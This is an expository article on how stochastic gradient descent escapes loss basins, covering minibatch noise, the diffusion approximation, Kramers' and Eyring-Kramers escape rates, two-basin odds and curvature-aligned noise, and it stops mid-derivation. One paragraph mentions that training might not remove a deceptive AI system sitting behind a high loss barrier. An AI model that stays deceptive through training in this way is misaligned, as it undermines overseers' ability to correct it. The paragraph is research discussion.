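# Barrier crossing and escape between loss basins under stochastic gradient noise

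## Loss basins, barriers and minibatch noise

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The aim is to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training examples. The loss is like the height of a landscape whose points are parameter settings. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the downhill direction from a small random sample of the examples, takes a short step, and repeats with a new sample. The random sampling makes the steps noisy, so some go uphill, and enough uphill steps in a row can carry the parameters out of one valley and into another. In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how long a particle pushed about by random forces stays in a valley. Since about 2015 machine learning theorists have applied similar mathematics to SGD to find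 out how long it takes to leave a valley and whether a training run lasts long enough for that to happen.

### The update and its noise

Write $\theta$ for the list of parameters and $L(\theta)$ for the loss, which is the average of the losses $\ell_i(\theta)$ on $n$ training examples. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Plain gradient descent moves the other way, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ sets. Each such step requires a pass over all $n$ examples, so SGD uses the average gradient on a minibatch of $B$ random examples instead. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, divide the result into two parts:

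$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k) - \eta\,\xi_k .$$

Here $\xi_k$ is the minibatch noise, the gradient on the minibatch minus the gradient on all the data. Its mean is zero because the gradient on a random minibatch equals the full gradient on average. As Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, SGD is exactly gradient descent with this extra term.

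A case with one parameter shows how the extra term can push uphill. Suppose that at some parameter value half the examples have gradient 3 and the other half −1. The full gradient is 1, so gradient descent lowers the parameter. SGD with a minibatch of one draws a −1 half the time, which raises both the parameter and the loss. With four independent draws, the average is negative only if all four are −1, which happens one time in sixteen.

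The covariance of the noise falls as one over the batch size. (A covariance matrix records how strongly a random vector varies in each direction, and which directions vary together.) Let $\Sigma(\theta)$ be the covariance of the gradient on a single random example. Covariances of independent quantities add, so the sum of $B$ independent gradients has covariance $B\Sigma$. To turn the sum into an average one divides by $B$, and that divides the covariance by $B^2$. What remains is $C = \Sigma/B$. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, give the exact expression for independent draws:

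$$C(\theta) = \frac{1}{B}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla \ell_i\,\nabla \ell_i^{\top} - \nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}\right].$$

The typical size of the noise is the square root of this, so a batch four times as large halves it. Training code often draws the examples of a minibatch without repeats, so the draws are not quite independent. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) also derives the covariance for this case, which is smaller by a further factor of $(n-B)/(n-1)$ and reaches zero when the minibatch is the whole dataset. With 50,000 examples and batches of 128, the correction reduces the covariance by about 0.25%. According to Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a correction of this kind applies only when training reuses a finite dataset. Minibatches of fresh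 samples follow the plain $1/B$ rule.

The bracket in the formula depends on $\theta$, so the strength of the noise does too. The noise is zero wherever the training loss is exactly zero. Ziyin and colleagues note that every $\ell_i$ must be zero there, since none can be negative. Each $\ell_i$ is then at its minimum and has zero gradient, so no minibatch moves the parameters of a network that fits its training data perfectly.

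### Basins, saddles and barriers

The simplest landscape with anything to escape from has one parameter $q$ and two valleys. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, uses the double well

$$L(q) = \tfrac14\,(q^2-1)^2 .$$

The curve is a rounded W, with minima at $q=-1$ and $q=1$, where the loss is zero, and a hump of height 1/4 between them at $q=0$. Noiseless gradient descent with a small learning rate converges to $-1$ if it starts to the left of the hump and to $1$ if it starts to the right. The set of starting points that lead to a given minimum is its loss basin, so the two basins here are the negative and the positive numbers. The barrier height is the loss at the top of the hump minus the loss at the minimum that the run is leaving, which is 1/4 in either direction.

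The curvature, given by the second derivative $3q^2-1$, is 2 at both minima and −1 at the hump. Near a minimum, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from it by $1-2\eta$, so a small displacement shrinks. The factor near the top of the hump is $1+\eta$, so displacements there grow, and even slight noise is enough to move a run off the top.

With many parameters, the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, replaces the single curvature. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of mutually perpendicular directions, and none is negative at a minimum. The hump becomes a saddle, shaped like a mountain pass where the ground falls away ahead and behind and rises on both sides. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, require the Hessian at the saddle between two valleys to have exactly one negative eigenvalue, and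 escape occurs along the corresponding direction.

The loss varies along the edge of a high-dimensional basin, so Furman and colleagues define the barrier as the lowest loss on the edge minus the loss at the minimum. By this definition, a high ridge with one deep notch is a low barrier. For the same reason, a rise in loss along the straight line between two trained networks does not show that a barrier separates them. Huang and Deng illustrate this with two solutions for which the straight line passes through high loss but a curved path stays low.

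The minima of large networks are often connected sets rather than isolated points. For example, in a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it does not change the network's output. A basin is then the set of all points from which moving downhill leads to the same connected set of minima.

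### From steps to a diffusion

An escape can take a very large number of small steps, which are unwieldy to follow one at a time. Theorists therefore replace them with a continuous random motion, called the diffusion approximation. Li, Tai and E (2018) derive it by matching the mean and covariance of each step in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*.

The first move is to count time in units of the learning rate. Training time is $t = k\eta$, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. One step changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L$ on average, which is $-\nabla L$ per unit of training time. The noise in one step has covariance $\eta^2 C$. One unit of training time contains $1/\eta$ steps, and the covariances of independent steps add, so the noise accumulates covariance $\eta C$ per unit of time. Brownian motion $W$, the continuous limit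 of a random walk, accumulates covariance 1 per unit of time in each direction and has to be scaled to match. In the form that Xie and colleagues use, the result is

$$d\theta = -\nabla L(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{2D(\theta)}\;dW, \qquad D = \frac{\eta}{2}\,C = \frac{\eta}{2B}\,\Sigma .$$

The diffusion coefficient $D$ measures the strength of the noise. It is generally a matrix, because minibatch noise is stronger in some directions than in others and tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss is most sharply curved. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, a single number is enough. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves $D$ unchanged. Lowering the learning rate alone weakens the noise and also makes each step cover less training time. Ten thousand steps cover 1,000 units of training time at a learning rate of 0.1, but only 100 at 0.01.

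Farid simulates this kind of motion in the double well at $D = 0.06$. The particle stays near one minimum for a long time, quickly crosses the barrier, and then stays near the other minimum.

Li and colleagues prove that, over a fixed stretch of training time, the average of any reasonably smooth function of the parameters differs between SGD and the diffusion by at most a constant times $\eta$. The result compares distributions, so one SGD run and one simulated path may look different. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) cites experiments in which diffusion approximations of this kind closely tracked their optimizers on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and on vision transformers.

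The diffusion approximation is harder to justify for escape than for ordinary training curves. Escape times can be very long, and the constant in the theorem depends on the length of the time interval, with errors accumulating as the interval grows. *A Rate Transfer Method* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by periodically restarting the diffusion from the current SGD iterate. Escape can also be rare. If the chance of crossing a barrier in a given period is one in a million, a guarantee that probabilities are right to within a few thousandths is no help, because the diffusion could be wrong about the chance of crossing by a factor of a hundred and still satisfy the guarantee.

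The diffusion approximation can also fail at large learning rates. According to *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026), the standard diffusion omits a term in the squared gradient that is of the same order in $\eta$ as the noise it keeps. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) finds that, in a simplified model, a diffusion with correctly matched covariance follows SGD less closely as the step size grows. In the double well, the minimum becomes unstable above $\eta = 1$ because the factor $1-2\eta$ is larger than one in magnitude. Near $\eta = 1.6$, Farid reports, gradient descent hops chaotically between the two wells without any noise, whereas a diffusion with $D = 0$ would never cross.

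The approximation is also not useful at very small learning rates. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman stress that, at a fixed batch size $B$, the variance of the random part of the path is of order $\eta/B$, so it vanishes as the learning rate $\eta$ goes to zero, leaving only noiseless descent. The approximation is useful at intermediate learning rates, where the steps are short enough to resemble continuous motion but the noise is not yet negligible.

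It also assumes that the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped). The central limit theorem justifies this when the noise is the sum of many independent contributions and no small group of them dominates. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) states the conditions and cautions that they must be verified. Xie and colleagues found that minibatch noise was close to Gaussian in a small network trained on handwritten digits, at least for batches larger than 16. Other researchers dispute that this holds generally.

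### The loss gap and the barrier

Both floors of the double well lie at the same height, so nothing is at stake in a crossing. Tilt the curve slightly by adding $0.01\,q$ to the loss. The left-hand floor drops to about −0.01 and the right-hand floor rises to about 0.01. The difference between the two minima, 0.02, is the loss gap. The barrier is now about 0.24 for a run leaving the right-hand basin and 0.26 for one leaving the left. (The two heights always differ by exactly the loss gap, since both end at the same saddle.)

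Making the original W ten times as tall without changing the tilt raises the barriers to about 2.49 and 2.51. The left-hand minimum still has a loss 0.02 lower than the right-hand one, but it is now far harder to reach.

The gap measures how much better one minimum is than the other, and the height of the barrier relative to the noise determines whether a run ever crosses between them. Each SGD step uses only the gradient at the current point, so the update never compares the two minima. At $q = 0.5$, the gradient leads to the right-hand minimum whether the left-hand one is better by 0.02 or by 0.2. The gap can affect where a run spends its time only if the run crosses the barrier, and probably only if it crosses many times in both directions, so that it spends more time on the better side. If it never crosses, its starting point and the first part of its path determine which minimum it reaches.

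The noise strength $D$ has the same units as the loss, so it can be compared directly with the loss gap and the barriers. In the earlier example, the gradient on a single example had variance 4, the batch size was 8 and the learning rate was 0.1. Then $C$ is 0.5 and $D$ is 0.025, which is slightly more than the loss gap and about a tenth of the lower barrier. In the taller well, $D$ is about a hundredth of the lower barrier. Furman and colleagues warn that a basin whose barrier is large relative to the noise can trap SGD for an extremely long time, and that larger batches or smaller steps make this worse.

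Arguments about whether training would remove deceptive AI systems depend on which of these situations real training resembles, because a deceptive system and an honest one might have nearly the same loss but be separated by a barrier. Theorists have proposed several incompatible laws for how long escape takes. According to Farid, as of November 2026 nobody had measured which one holds in language model pretraining.

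## Kramers' escape formula and when two basins are compared

The escape problem has an older form in chemistry, where a molecule reacts when thermal fluctuations carry it out of an energy valley and over a barrier. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, traces the first formula for the waiting time to van 't Hoff and its physical justification to Arrhenius. In this formula, the time grows exponentially with the barrier height divided by the noise strength, but the constant multiplying the exponential is unspecified. Eyring in 1935 and Kramers in 1940 supplied that constant, which makes it possible to convert a barrier and a noise strength into a number of training steps.

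The derivation assumes that the noise strength $D$ is the same everywhere and in every direction, although minibatch noise varies with both position and direction. The constant-noise case is still the best place to start because one can work it out entirely by hand, including the conditions under which a loss gap affects where a run ends.

### The escape rate with one parameter

Suppose the loss has a minimum at $a$, a barrier to its right that peaks at $b$, and another basin beyond the barrier. Consider many runs, all in the left-hand basin, and let $P(\theta)$ be the density of runs at $\theta$. The escape rate $r$ is the number of runs that cross $b$ per unit of training time, divided by the number still in the left-hand basin. Xie and colleagues compute the numerator and denominator separately.

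The number in the basin is the easier one. Well before the first escapes, the pull of the gradient and the spreading effect of the noise come into balance, and the density takes the form

$$P(\theta) = P(a)\,e^{-[L(\theta)-L(a)]/D} .$$

Runs are rare wherever the loss is more than a few $D$ above the minimum. Close to $a$ the loss is nearly a parabola with curvature $L''(a)$, so the density is a bell curve with variance $D/L''(a)$. The area under it is the number of runs in the basin:

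$$N = P(a)\sqrt{\frac{2\pi D}{L''(a)}} .$$

For the flow over the top, write $J$ for the current, the net number of runs that pass a given point per unit of training time. The gradient contributes $-P L'$. The noise, which moves runs from crowded places to empty ones, contributes $-D P'$. The two terms combine into one derivative:

$$J = -D\,e^{-L/D}\,\frac{d}{d\theta}\!\left[e^{L/D}P\right].$$

Escape is slow, so the flow is nearly steady, and a steady flow has the same $J$ at every point between the minimum and the far side of the barrier. (Otherwise runs would pile up somewhere.) Now multiply both sides by $e^{L/D}/D$ and integrate from $a$ to a point $c$ beyond the top. Hardly any runs have reached $c$ yet, so $P(c)$ is practically zero and only the term at $a$ survives:

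$$J\int_a^c e^{L(\theta)/D}\,d\theta = D\,P(a)\,e^{L(a)/D} .$$

If the barrier is many times $D$, the integrand is enormous at the top and negligible elsewhere. The loss near $b$ is an upside-down parabola, which makes the integral approximately $e^{L(b)/D}\sqrt{2\pi D/|L''(b)|}$. When one divides $J$ by $N$, the density $P(a)$ cancels, and so do the factors of $D$ outside the exponential. What remains is Kramers' rate:

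$$r = \frac{J}{N} = \frac{\sqrt{L''(a)\,|L''(b)|}}{2\pi}\;e^{-\Delta L/D}, \qquad \Delta L = L(b)-L(a).$$

The mean escape time $\tau$ is $1/r$ in units of training time, and dividing it by the learning rate gives the number of steps.

The exponent contains the height of the barrier and nothing about its width. Berglund's account of large-deviation theory, the mathematics of rare events, explains why. Under weak noise, the probability that a run follows a particular path $\varphi(t)$ is roughly $e^{-I/2D}$, where the cost

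$$I = \tfrac12\int \|\dot\varphi + \nabla L\|^2\,dt$$

adds up how far the motion departs from gradient descent. Going downhill along the gradient costs nothing. The cheapest way up is gradient descent played backwards, with velocity $+\nabla L$, and its cost is $2\int \nabla L\cdot\dot\varphi\,dt$. That integral is just the total rise in loss, so the cost is $2\Delta L$ and the probability is about $e^{-\Delta L/D}$, however long the slope.

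Farid's double well has a barrier of 1/4 and curvatures of 2 and −1. At a noise strength of $D = 0.06$, the formula gives an escape rate of 0.0035, or a mean wait of about 287 units of training time. With a single parameter, the mean wait can also be computed exactly from a double integral that Berglund writes out, which evaluates numerically to about 325. The formula's wait is therefore only 12% too short, even though the barrier is only four times $D$. Making the well ten times as tall also makes the curvatures ten times as large, which alone would make escape ten times faster. But the barrier is then 42 times $D$, and the mean wait rises to about $5\times10^{17}$.

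Berglund describes an escape as a series of independent attempts. In each fixed stretch of time, a run has a small chance of getting out, and if it fails, it falls back to the bottom and starts again. The waiting times therefore follow an exponential distribution with mean $\tau$. A run that has stayed in a basin for a million steps is no more likely to leave soon than one that has just arrived. The chance of leaving within a training time $T$ is $1-e^{-T/\tau}$, which is approximately $T/\tau$ when $T$ is much shorter than $\tau$.

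### Many parameters

With many parameters the formula, now usually called the Eyring–Kramers law, reads

$$\tau \approx \frac{2\pi}{|\lambda_1(b)|}\,\sqrt{\frac{|\det H(b)|}{\det H(a)}}\;\,e^{\Delta L/D} .$$

Here $H(a)$ and $H(b)$ are the Hessians at the minimum and at the saddle, and $\lambda_1(b)$ is the only negative eigenvalue of $H(b)$. The determinant of each Hessian is the product of all the curvatures at that point. Berglund credits the first full proof, published in 2004, to Bovier, Eckhoff, Gayrard and Klein.

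The exponential is the same as before, but the factor in front of it depends on how wide the saddle is relative to the basin. Low curvature at the minimum means a wide basin in which a run seldom comes near the saddle, so escape takes longer. Low curvature in the sideways directions at the saddle means a wide saddle that a run is more likely to reach. If the saddle has half the curvature of the minimum in ten sideways directions, escape is $\sqrt{2^{10}} = 32$ times faster than if the curvatures were equal. Lowering the barrier by only $3.5\,D$ would have the same effect.

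In a network with a million parameters, though, small differences add up. If the pass were 1% steeper than the basin in each of a million directions, the prefactor would lengthen the escape by a factor of about $e^{5000}$, the same effect as raising the barrier by $5{,}000\,D$. Hu, Li and colleagues (2017) warn about this regime in *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent*. The theorem takes the noise to zero while the number of parameters stays fixed. They give a million parameters and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ as typical for deep learning, and they know of no mathematical theory of escape when the product of the two is large.

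The derivation also assumes that the noise is weak, which Xie and colleagues take to mean that the barrier is above about $6D$. It assumes local equilibrium, meaning that runs spread through the whole basin long before they leave it, so that the bell curve in the first step applies. Finally, it covers only one pass. Where several lead out of the basin, Xie and colleagues add up their rates, so escape through ten equally high passes is ten times faster than through one.

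Curvatures of exactly zero are harder to handle, and large networks have them because their minima often form connected sets along which the loss does not change. Berglund notes that Kramers' law cannot hold as it stands when a Hessian is singular, because the prefactor would be zero or infinite. Its true value then depends on the higher-order terms of the loss. In one of Berglund's examples, a saddle is about to split into two, and the loss in one sideways direction rises only as the fourth power of the distance. The prefactor there shrinks as $D^{1/4}$, so noise ten thousand times weaker makes it only ten times smaller, a minor change compared with that in the exponential factor.

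### The two-basin rate equation

Because each crossing is quick and each stay is long, we can ignore a run's position within a basin and track only which basin it is in. Di Gesù, Lelièvre and colleagues (2016) justify this step mathematically in *Jump Markov models and transition state theory*. They use the quasi-stationary distribution, which is the distribution that the position settles into among runs that have not yet left the basin, to replace the continuous motion with random jumps between basins and to estimate the error from using Eyring–Kramers rates for the jumps.

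Call the basins A and B, and let A have the lower minimum. Let $r_A$ be the rate of leaving A and $r_B$ the rate of leaving B. The probability $p_A$ of being in A falls as runs leave and rises as others arrive:

$$\frac{dp_A}{dt} = -r_A\,p_A + r_B\,(1-p_A).$$

The solution is

$$p_A(t) = p_A^{\infty} + \left[p_A(0)-p_A^{\infty}\right]e^{-(r_A+r_B)\,t}, \qquad p_A^{\infty}=\frac{r_B}{r_A+r_B}.$$

The memory of the starting basin, $p_A(0)$, fades at the total rate $r_A+r_B$. Once it has gone, the odds of A against B are $r_B/r_A$. Putting in the Eyring–Kramers rates gives

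$$\frac{p_A^{\infty}}{p_B^{\infty}} = \sqrt{\frac{\det H_B}{\det H_A}}\;\,e^{(L_B-L_A)/D} .$$

Both escape rates contain the same saddle, so its height and curvatures cancel in their ratio, leaving only the loss gap and the shapes of the two basins. This ratio sets the long-run odds of finding a run in each basin, so the barrier affects only how quickly runs approach those odds.

In the tilted double well, with a loss gap of 0.02, barriers of about 0.24 and 0.26, and a noise strength of 0.025, the long-run odds are $e^{0.8}$, or 2.2 to 1 in favour of the lower side. The influence of the starting side fades over about 45,000 units of training time, which is 450,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The well that is ten times as tall has the same gap and the same long-run odds, but reaching them would take more than $10^{42}$ units.

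The shapes of the basins can easily outweigh the gap in loss. If the lower basin has twice the curvature of the other in ten directions, the square root favours the wider basin by 32 to 1, and the lower minimum must be $3.5\,D$ below the other for the odds to be even. Stronger noise shrinks the loss term but doesn't change the curvature term, so it shifts the odds towards the wider basin.

Real landscapes have more than two basins, which makes mean escape times harder to interpret. Berglund gives an example with three wells. Nearly every run that starts in the shallowest well goes quickly and directly to the deepest, but a tiny fraction falls into the third well and stays there so long that it dominates the average. If one run in a thousand took ten million units of time and the rest took a hundred, the mean would be about 10,000, a hundred times longer than a typical run.

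### How long a run has to be

Let $T$ be the training time of a run. If $(r_A+r_B)\,T$ is well above one, the run crosses between the basins many times, and where it ends no longer depends on where it started. The loss gap then has its full effect on the final basin. In this case the two basins are compared, through repeated crossings rather than at any single step. If $(r_A+r_B)\,T$ is far below one, the run almost certainly ends in the basin where it started, regardless of the loss gap. When the product equals one, the distribution has moved 63% of the way from its starting point to the long-run odds.

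In one example, two basins differ in loss by 0.001, and a run leaving the worse basin must cross a barrier of 0.03. The curvature is 10 at both minima and −10 at the saddle. The noise strength is 0.001, which a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 20 and a single-example gradient variance of 4 would produce. The run lasts a million steps, or 10,000 units of training time at this learning rate.

The gap equals $D$, so the long-run odds are $e^1$, about 2.7 to 1. The barrier is $30\,D$. Kramers' formula with one parameter gives

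$$r_B = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,e^{-30} \approx 1.5\times10^{-13},$$

and multiplying by 10,000 gives a chance of crossing during the run of about one in a billion ($1.5\times10^{-9}$). The mean escape time is nearly $7\times10^{14}$ steps. If a thousand such runs began with 500 in each basin, the long-run odds would call for a split of 731 to 269. After a million steps the split would still be 500 to 500.

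How low would the barrier have to be? Setting $r_B T = 1$ and solving for the height gives the highest barrier that a run is likely to cross:

$$\Delta L_{\max} = D\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{L''(a)\,|L''(b)|}}{2\pi}\;T\right).$$

In the example this is $9.7\,D$. Because $T$ is inside a logarithm, a run a thousand times longer, a billion steps, reaches barriers only $6.9\,D$ higher. Crossing the barrier of $30\,D$ would take a run nearly 700 million times longer than the original. The number of parallel passes enters the logarithm in the same way, so nearly 700 million passes of equal height would also make up the difference. A large network might conceivably have that many, and the formula alone cannot rule it out.

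Adding noise raises the chance of crossing far more than running for longer does. Halving the batch size to 10 doubles $D$ and raises that chance from one in a billion to one in 200. With batches of 5, the barrier is only $7.5\,D$, and the mean time to escape the worse basin is about a ninth of the length of the run. But more noise also weakens the preference for the better basin. The long-run odds in its favor fall from 2.7 to 1.6 with batches of 10, and to 1.3 with batches of 5.

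Under constant noise, this trade-off limits the effect of a loss gap on the odds. A run with the example's budget crosses a barrier only if $D$ is at least about a tenth of the barrier height, so the exponent in the long-run odds is at most about ten times the ratio of the loss gap to the barrier height. For the example's gap and barrier, the best attainable odds are roughly 1.4 to 1. The loss gap would have to be at least about a quarter of the barrier height to produce odds of ten to one on its own. A small loss advantage behind a high barrier therefore has almost no effect at any noise level, because noise strong enough to carry the run across also makes the odds nearly even.

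These results are very sensitive to $D$. An error of a factor of two changed the answer by a factor of several million. Momentum, which most training runs use, makes $D$ easy to get wrong. According to Huang and Deng, a momentum parameter $m$ multiplies the effective temperature, which plays the part of $D$, by $1/(1-m)$, or ten at the common setting of $m = 0.9$. If the learning rate stayed the same, the barrier in the example would be only $3D$ high because $D$ would be ten times larger. Runs would then cross freely, and the long-run odds would be nearly even, at 1.1 to 1.

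Fluctuations in the training loss are a poor guide to whether a run can cross the barrier. In a parabolic basin, constant noise raises the average loss by $D/2$ for every direction in parameter space. With a hundred directions and $D=0.001$, the loss averages about 0.05 above the minimum, which is higher than the barrier of 0.03. The run still stays in the basin because nearly all of the excess loss comes from directions that do not lead to the pass.

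### The first uses of the formula for neural networks

Interest in escape times grew out of a puzzle about batch size. In 2017 Keskar and colleagues proposed from experiments that training with large batches tends to end in sharp minima, which have high curvature, and that networks at such minima do worse on new data. An attractive explanation was that the noise from small batches pushes a run out of sharp minima.

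Hu and colleagues proved that, as the learning rate $\eta$ goes to zero, the diffusion needs a number of steps of order $e^{C/\eta}$ to leave the neighbourhood of a minimum, where the constant $C$ depends on the loss and the noise. Leaving a saddle is a different matter. If the steepest downward curvature there is $\gamma$, the number of steps is at most about $\frac{1}{2\gamma}\,\eta^{-1}\ln \eta^{-1}$. With a curvature of 10 and a learning rate of 0.01, that comes to 23 steps, against the $7\times10^{14}$ for leaving the basin in the example above. They are careful to add that they have proved the diffusion approximation only over a fixed stretch of training time, so neither figure is a theorem about SGD itself. (They also quote the Eyring–Kramers law with $\sqrt\eta$ in the place of the noise strength. This looks like a slip, since their own equation implies a strength proportional to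 $\eta$.)

They also cite a classical result on simulated annealing, in which the noise starts strong and is gradually reduced. The diffusion ends up at the global minimum if the noise strength $D$ falls no faster than a sufficiently large constant divided by the logarithm of the training time $T$. The logarithm comes from Kramers' formula, which implies that the highest barrier within reach is about $D\ln T$. The noise therefore has to fall slowly enough to keep that product above the barriers that matter. Such a schedule is too slow to be practical, because halving the noise requires squaring the training time, for instance from 10,000 units to 100 million.

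In *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) derived the long-run odds of two minima without calculating an escape time. They obtained the formula with the loss gap and the Hessian determinants, and concluded that a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size favours wide minima over deep ones. (The exponent they print is a quarter of what their own diffusion equation implies. It should be the gap divided by $D$.) They acknowledged that the result requires exponentially long training and that its assumptions are too restrictive to carry over directly to practice. Their experiments do support the role of the ratio. A standard image-recognition network had nearly the same learning curve with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 as with 0.005 and batches of 640. This agreement shows that $D$ is a sensible measure of the noise, but not that any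 run crossed a barrier.

Dai and Zhu (2018), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, treated finite training and the long run separately. For finite training they used the Eyring–Kramers law, in which the batch size appears in the exponent, so a large batch can trap a run in a sharp minimum. In the long run, the odds between two minima with equal loss depend only on their Hessian determinants, and the flatter one is favored at every batch size. If this theory is right, the effect that Keskar and colleagues observed cannot be a long-run effect, and it is evidence that ordinary training stops long before the long-run odds apply. Dai and Zhu likewise concluded that nothing about finite training can be inferred from results about the stationary distribution. They estimated the time to reach that distribution at up to $e^d$ for $d$ parameters.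 Their estimate ignores the actual barriers, whereas the time given by the two-basin equation can be short or long depending on $\Delta L/D$.

Dai and Zhu trained small networks on handwritten digits for 180 passes through the data, with ten runs for each of three settings. Two settings with the same ratio of learning rate to batch size ended at minima of very similar sharpness, and runs with a ratio ten times smaller moved towards flat minima more slowly. Both findings fit the theory. But Dai and Zhu tracked the sharpness of the current point and recorded no escapes, so they did not test the exponential in the formula.

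Jastrzębski and colleagues assumed noise of equal strength in every direction, as did Dai and Zhu. Huang and Deng accept the exponential law only for that idealised case and hold that it breaks down for SGD. In *Quasi–potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function* (2019), Hu, Zhu and colleagues constructed a two-well example in which direction-dependent noise can leave SGD, in the long run, in a minimum other than the one with the lowest loss.

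## Escape when the noise depends on direction and position

In Kramers' formula, the noise strength $D$ is a single constant. If it instead varies with direction (anisotropic noise) and with position, the exponent of the escape time changes, and even a small change there can greatly alter the escape time. The variation also affects where SGD spends most of its time in the long run, which can be a slightly flatter basin rather than one with a lower loss.

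### Why the noise follows the curvature

A model of a biased coin with a single parameter $\theta$ gives heads the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome, so the gradient is $p-1$ on heads and $p$ on tails. If 80% of the training examples are heads, the loss is lowest at $p=0.8$, where the gradient is −0.2 on heads and 0.8 on tails. Across the examples, the gradient has mean zero and variance 0.16. The second derivative of the loss is $p(1-p)$, which is also 0.16 at this point.

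This equality holds for any loss that is the negative logarithm of a probability. Differentiating $\ell = -\log p$ twice gives

$$\nabla^2 \ell = \nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^{\top} - \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p} .$$

If each outcome occurs with the probability $p$ that the model gives it, the last term averages to the second derivative of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always one, so the term vanishes. The average of what remains, $\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^{\top}$, is the Fisher information matrix, and at a minimum, where the mean gradient is zero, it is also the covariance of the gradient on one example. The minibatch noise and its strength are therefore

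$$C \approx \frac{H}{B}, \qquad D \approx \frac{\eta}{2B}\,H .$$

The noise is strong where the loss is steeply curved and absent along flat directions. Xie and colleagues compared $C$ with $H/B$ in a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits and found a correlation of up to 0.999. On a second dataset, describing the handwriting in a medieval Bible, the noise was 1.004 times $H/B$. The relation held roughly even in an untrained network, far from any minimum.

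The condition behind the argument fails for a network that has memorised its training set. Suppose the network gives every correct answer a probability of 0.99. Those probabilities would be accurate if it made one error in a hundred examples, but it makes none. The squared gradient with respect to its output is $0.01^2$, or 0.0001, while the curvature is $0.99\times0.01$, about a hundred times larger. The noise is therefore about a hundred times weaker than $H/B$.

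Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a looser form of alignment without assuming that the model's probabilities are right. Their network has one hidden layer, fixed output weights and a squared loss, and its output stays at least $\delta$ away from the labels 0 and 1. Near a minimum where every error is at most $\delta+\varepsilon$, the Fisher matrix lies between $\delta^2$ and $(\delta+\varepsilon)^2$ times the Hessian. So the noise has nearly the same shape as the Hessian, but its size depends on how large the remaining errors are.

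### A measure of alignment

Zhu and colleagues wanted to know whether this shape helps a run to leave a minimum. Their measure, the escaping efficiency, is the average rise in loss a short time after a run starts at the minimum. Over a small interval $dt$ of training time, the noise moves the parameters by a random amount with covariance $2D\,dt$. A random step in a curved landscape raises the loss on average by half the curvature times the variance of the step, and the gradient lowers it again:

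$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Tr}(HD) - \|\nabla L\|^2\big].$$

The gradient is zero at the minimum, so the loss first rises by about $t\operatorname{Tr}(HD)$. The trace is the sum, over all directions, of the curvature times the noise in each direction.

With a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, splitting 2 units of noise evenly between them gives a trace of 101. Putting all the noise in the steep direction gives 200, and putting it all in the flat direction gives 2. If the two curvatures were equal, the split would not affect the trace.

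The advantage can be much larger in a network, where most of the strength of isotropic noise (equally strong in all directions) goes into directions that are nearly flat. Zhu and colleagues consider a loss with $N$ parameters in which all but a few curvatures are smaller than the largest by a factor of at least $N^d$, with $d$ above 1/2. The advantage of aligned noise over isotropic noise of the same total strength is then a factor that grows as $N^{2d-1}$. This factor can never exceed $N$, so the rule makes sense only up to $d=1$. In their network with 11,330 parameters, the 140th largest curvature was about 1% of the largest, or roughly $1/\sqrt N$, which is where the condition begins to hold.

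The trace describes only the initial rise in loss. In a parabolic basin, the average loss eventually settles at $\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}(D)$ above the minimum, whatever the curvature. Aligned noise brings the loss to this level sooner but does not raise the level. Zhu and colleagues link their measure to escape through Markov's inequality, which says that the chance of rising at least $\delta$ above the minimum is at most the average rise divided by $\delta$. This is an upper bound, so a small trace rules out rapid escape, but a large trace does not guarantee it. In their experiments, runs with aligned noise did escape sharp minima where runs with isotropic noise of equal size stayed trapped. Late in training, the trace was ten million times smaller than at the start, which they took as a sign that SGD had reached a minimum it would practically never leave.

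### The escape time with curvature in the exponent

An actual escape time requires following the noise all the way to the saddle. With one parameter and a noise strength $D(\theta)$ that varies with position, the net flow of runs past a point is

$$J = -L'P - (DP)' ,$$

where $P$ is again the density of runs. If there is almost no flow, $DP$ falls off as $e^{-\int L'/D\,d\theta}$. The exponent of the escape time is therefore

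$$\int_a^b \frac{L'(\theta)}{D(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

in place of $\Delta L/D$. Each stretch of the climb counts in inverse proportion to the noise there, so a quiet stretch costs more than a noisy stretch of the same height.

Xie and colleagues approximate the integral with two noise levels. Let $H_a$ be the curvature at the minimum in the direction of escape and $H_b$ the negative curvature at the saddle. They assume that a run climbs the first fraction $s$ of the barrier with the noise strength found at the minimum, $D_a = \eta H_a/2B$, and the rest with the noise strength at the saddle, $D_b=\eta|H_b|/2B$. The exponent, $K$ for short, becomes

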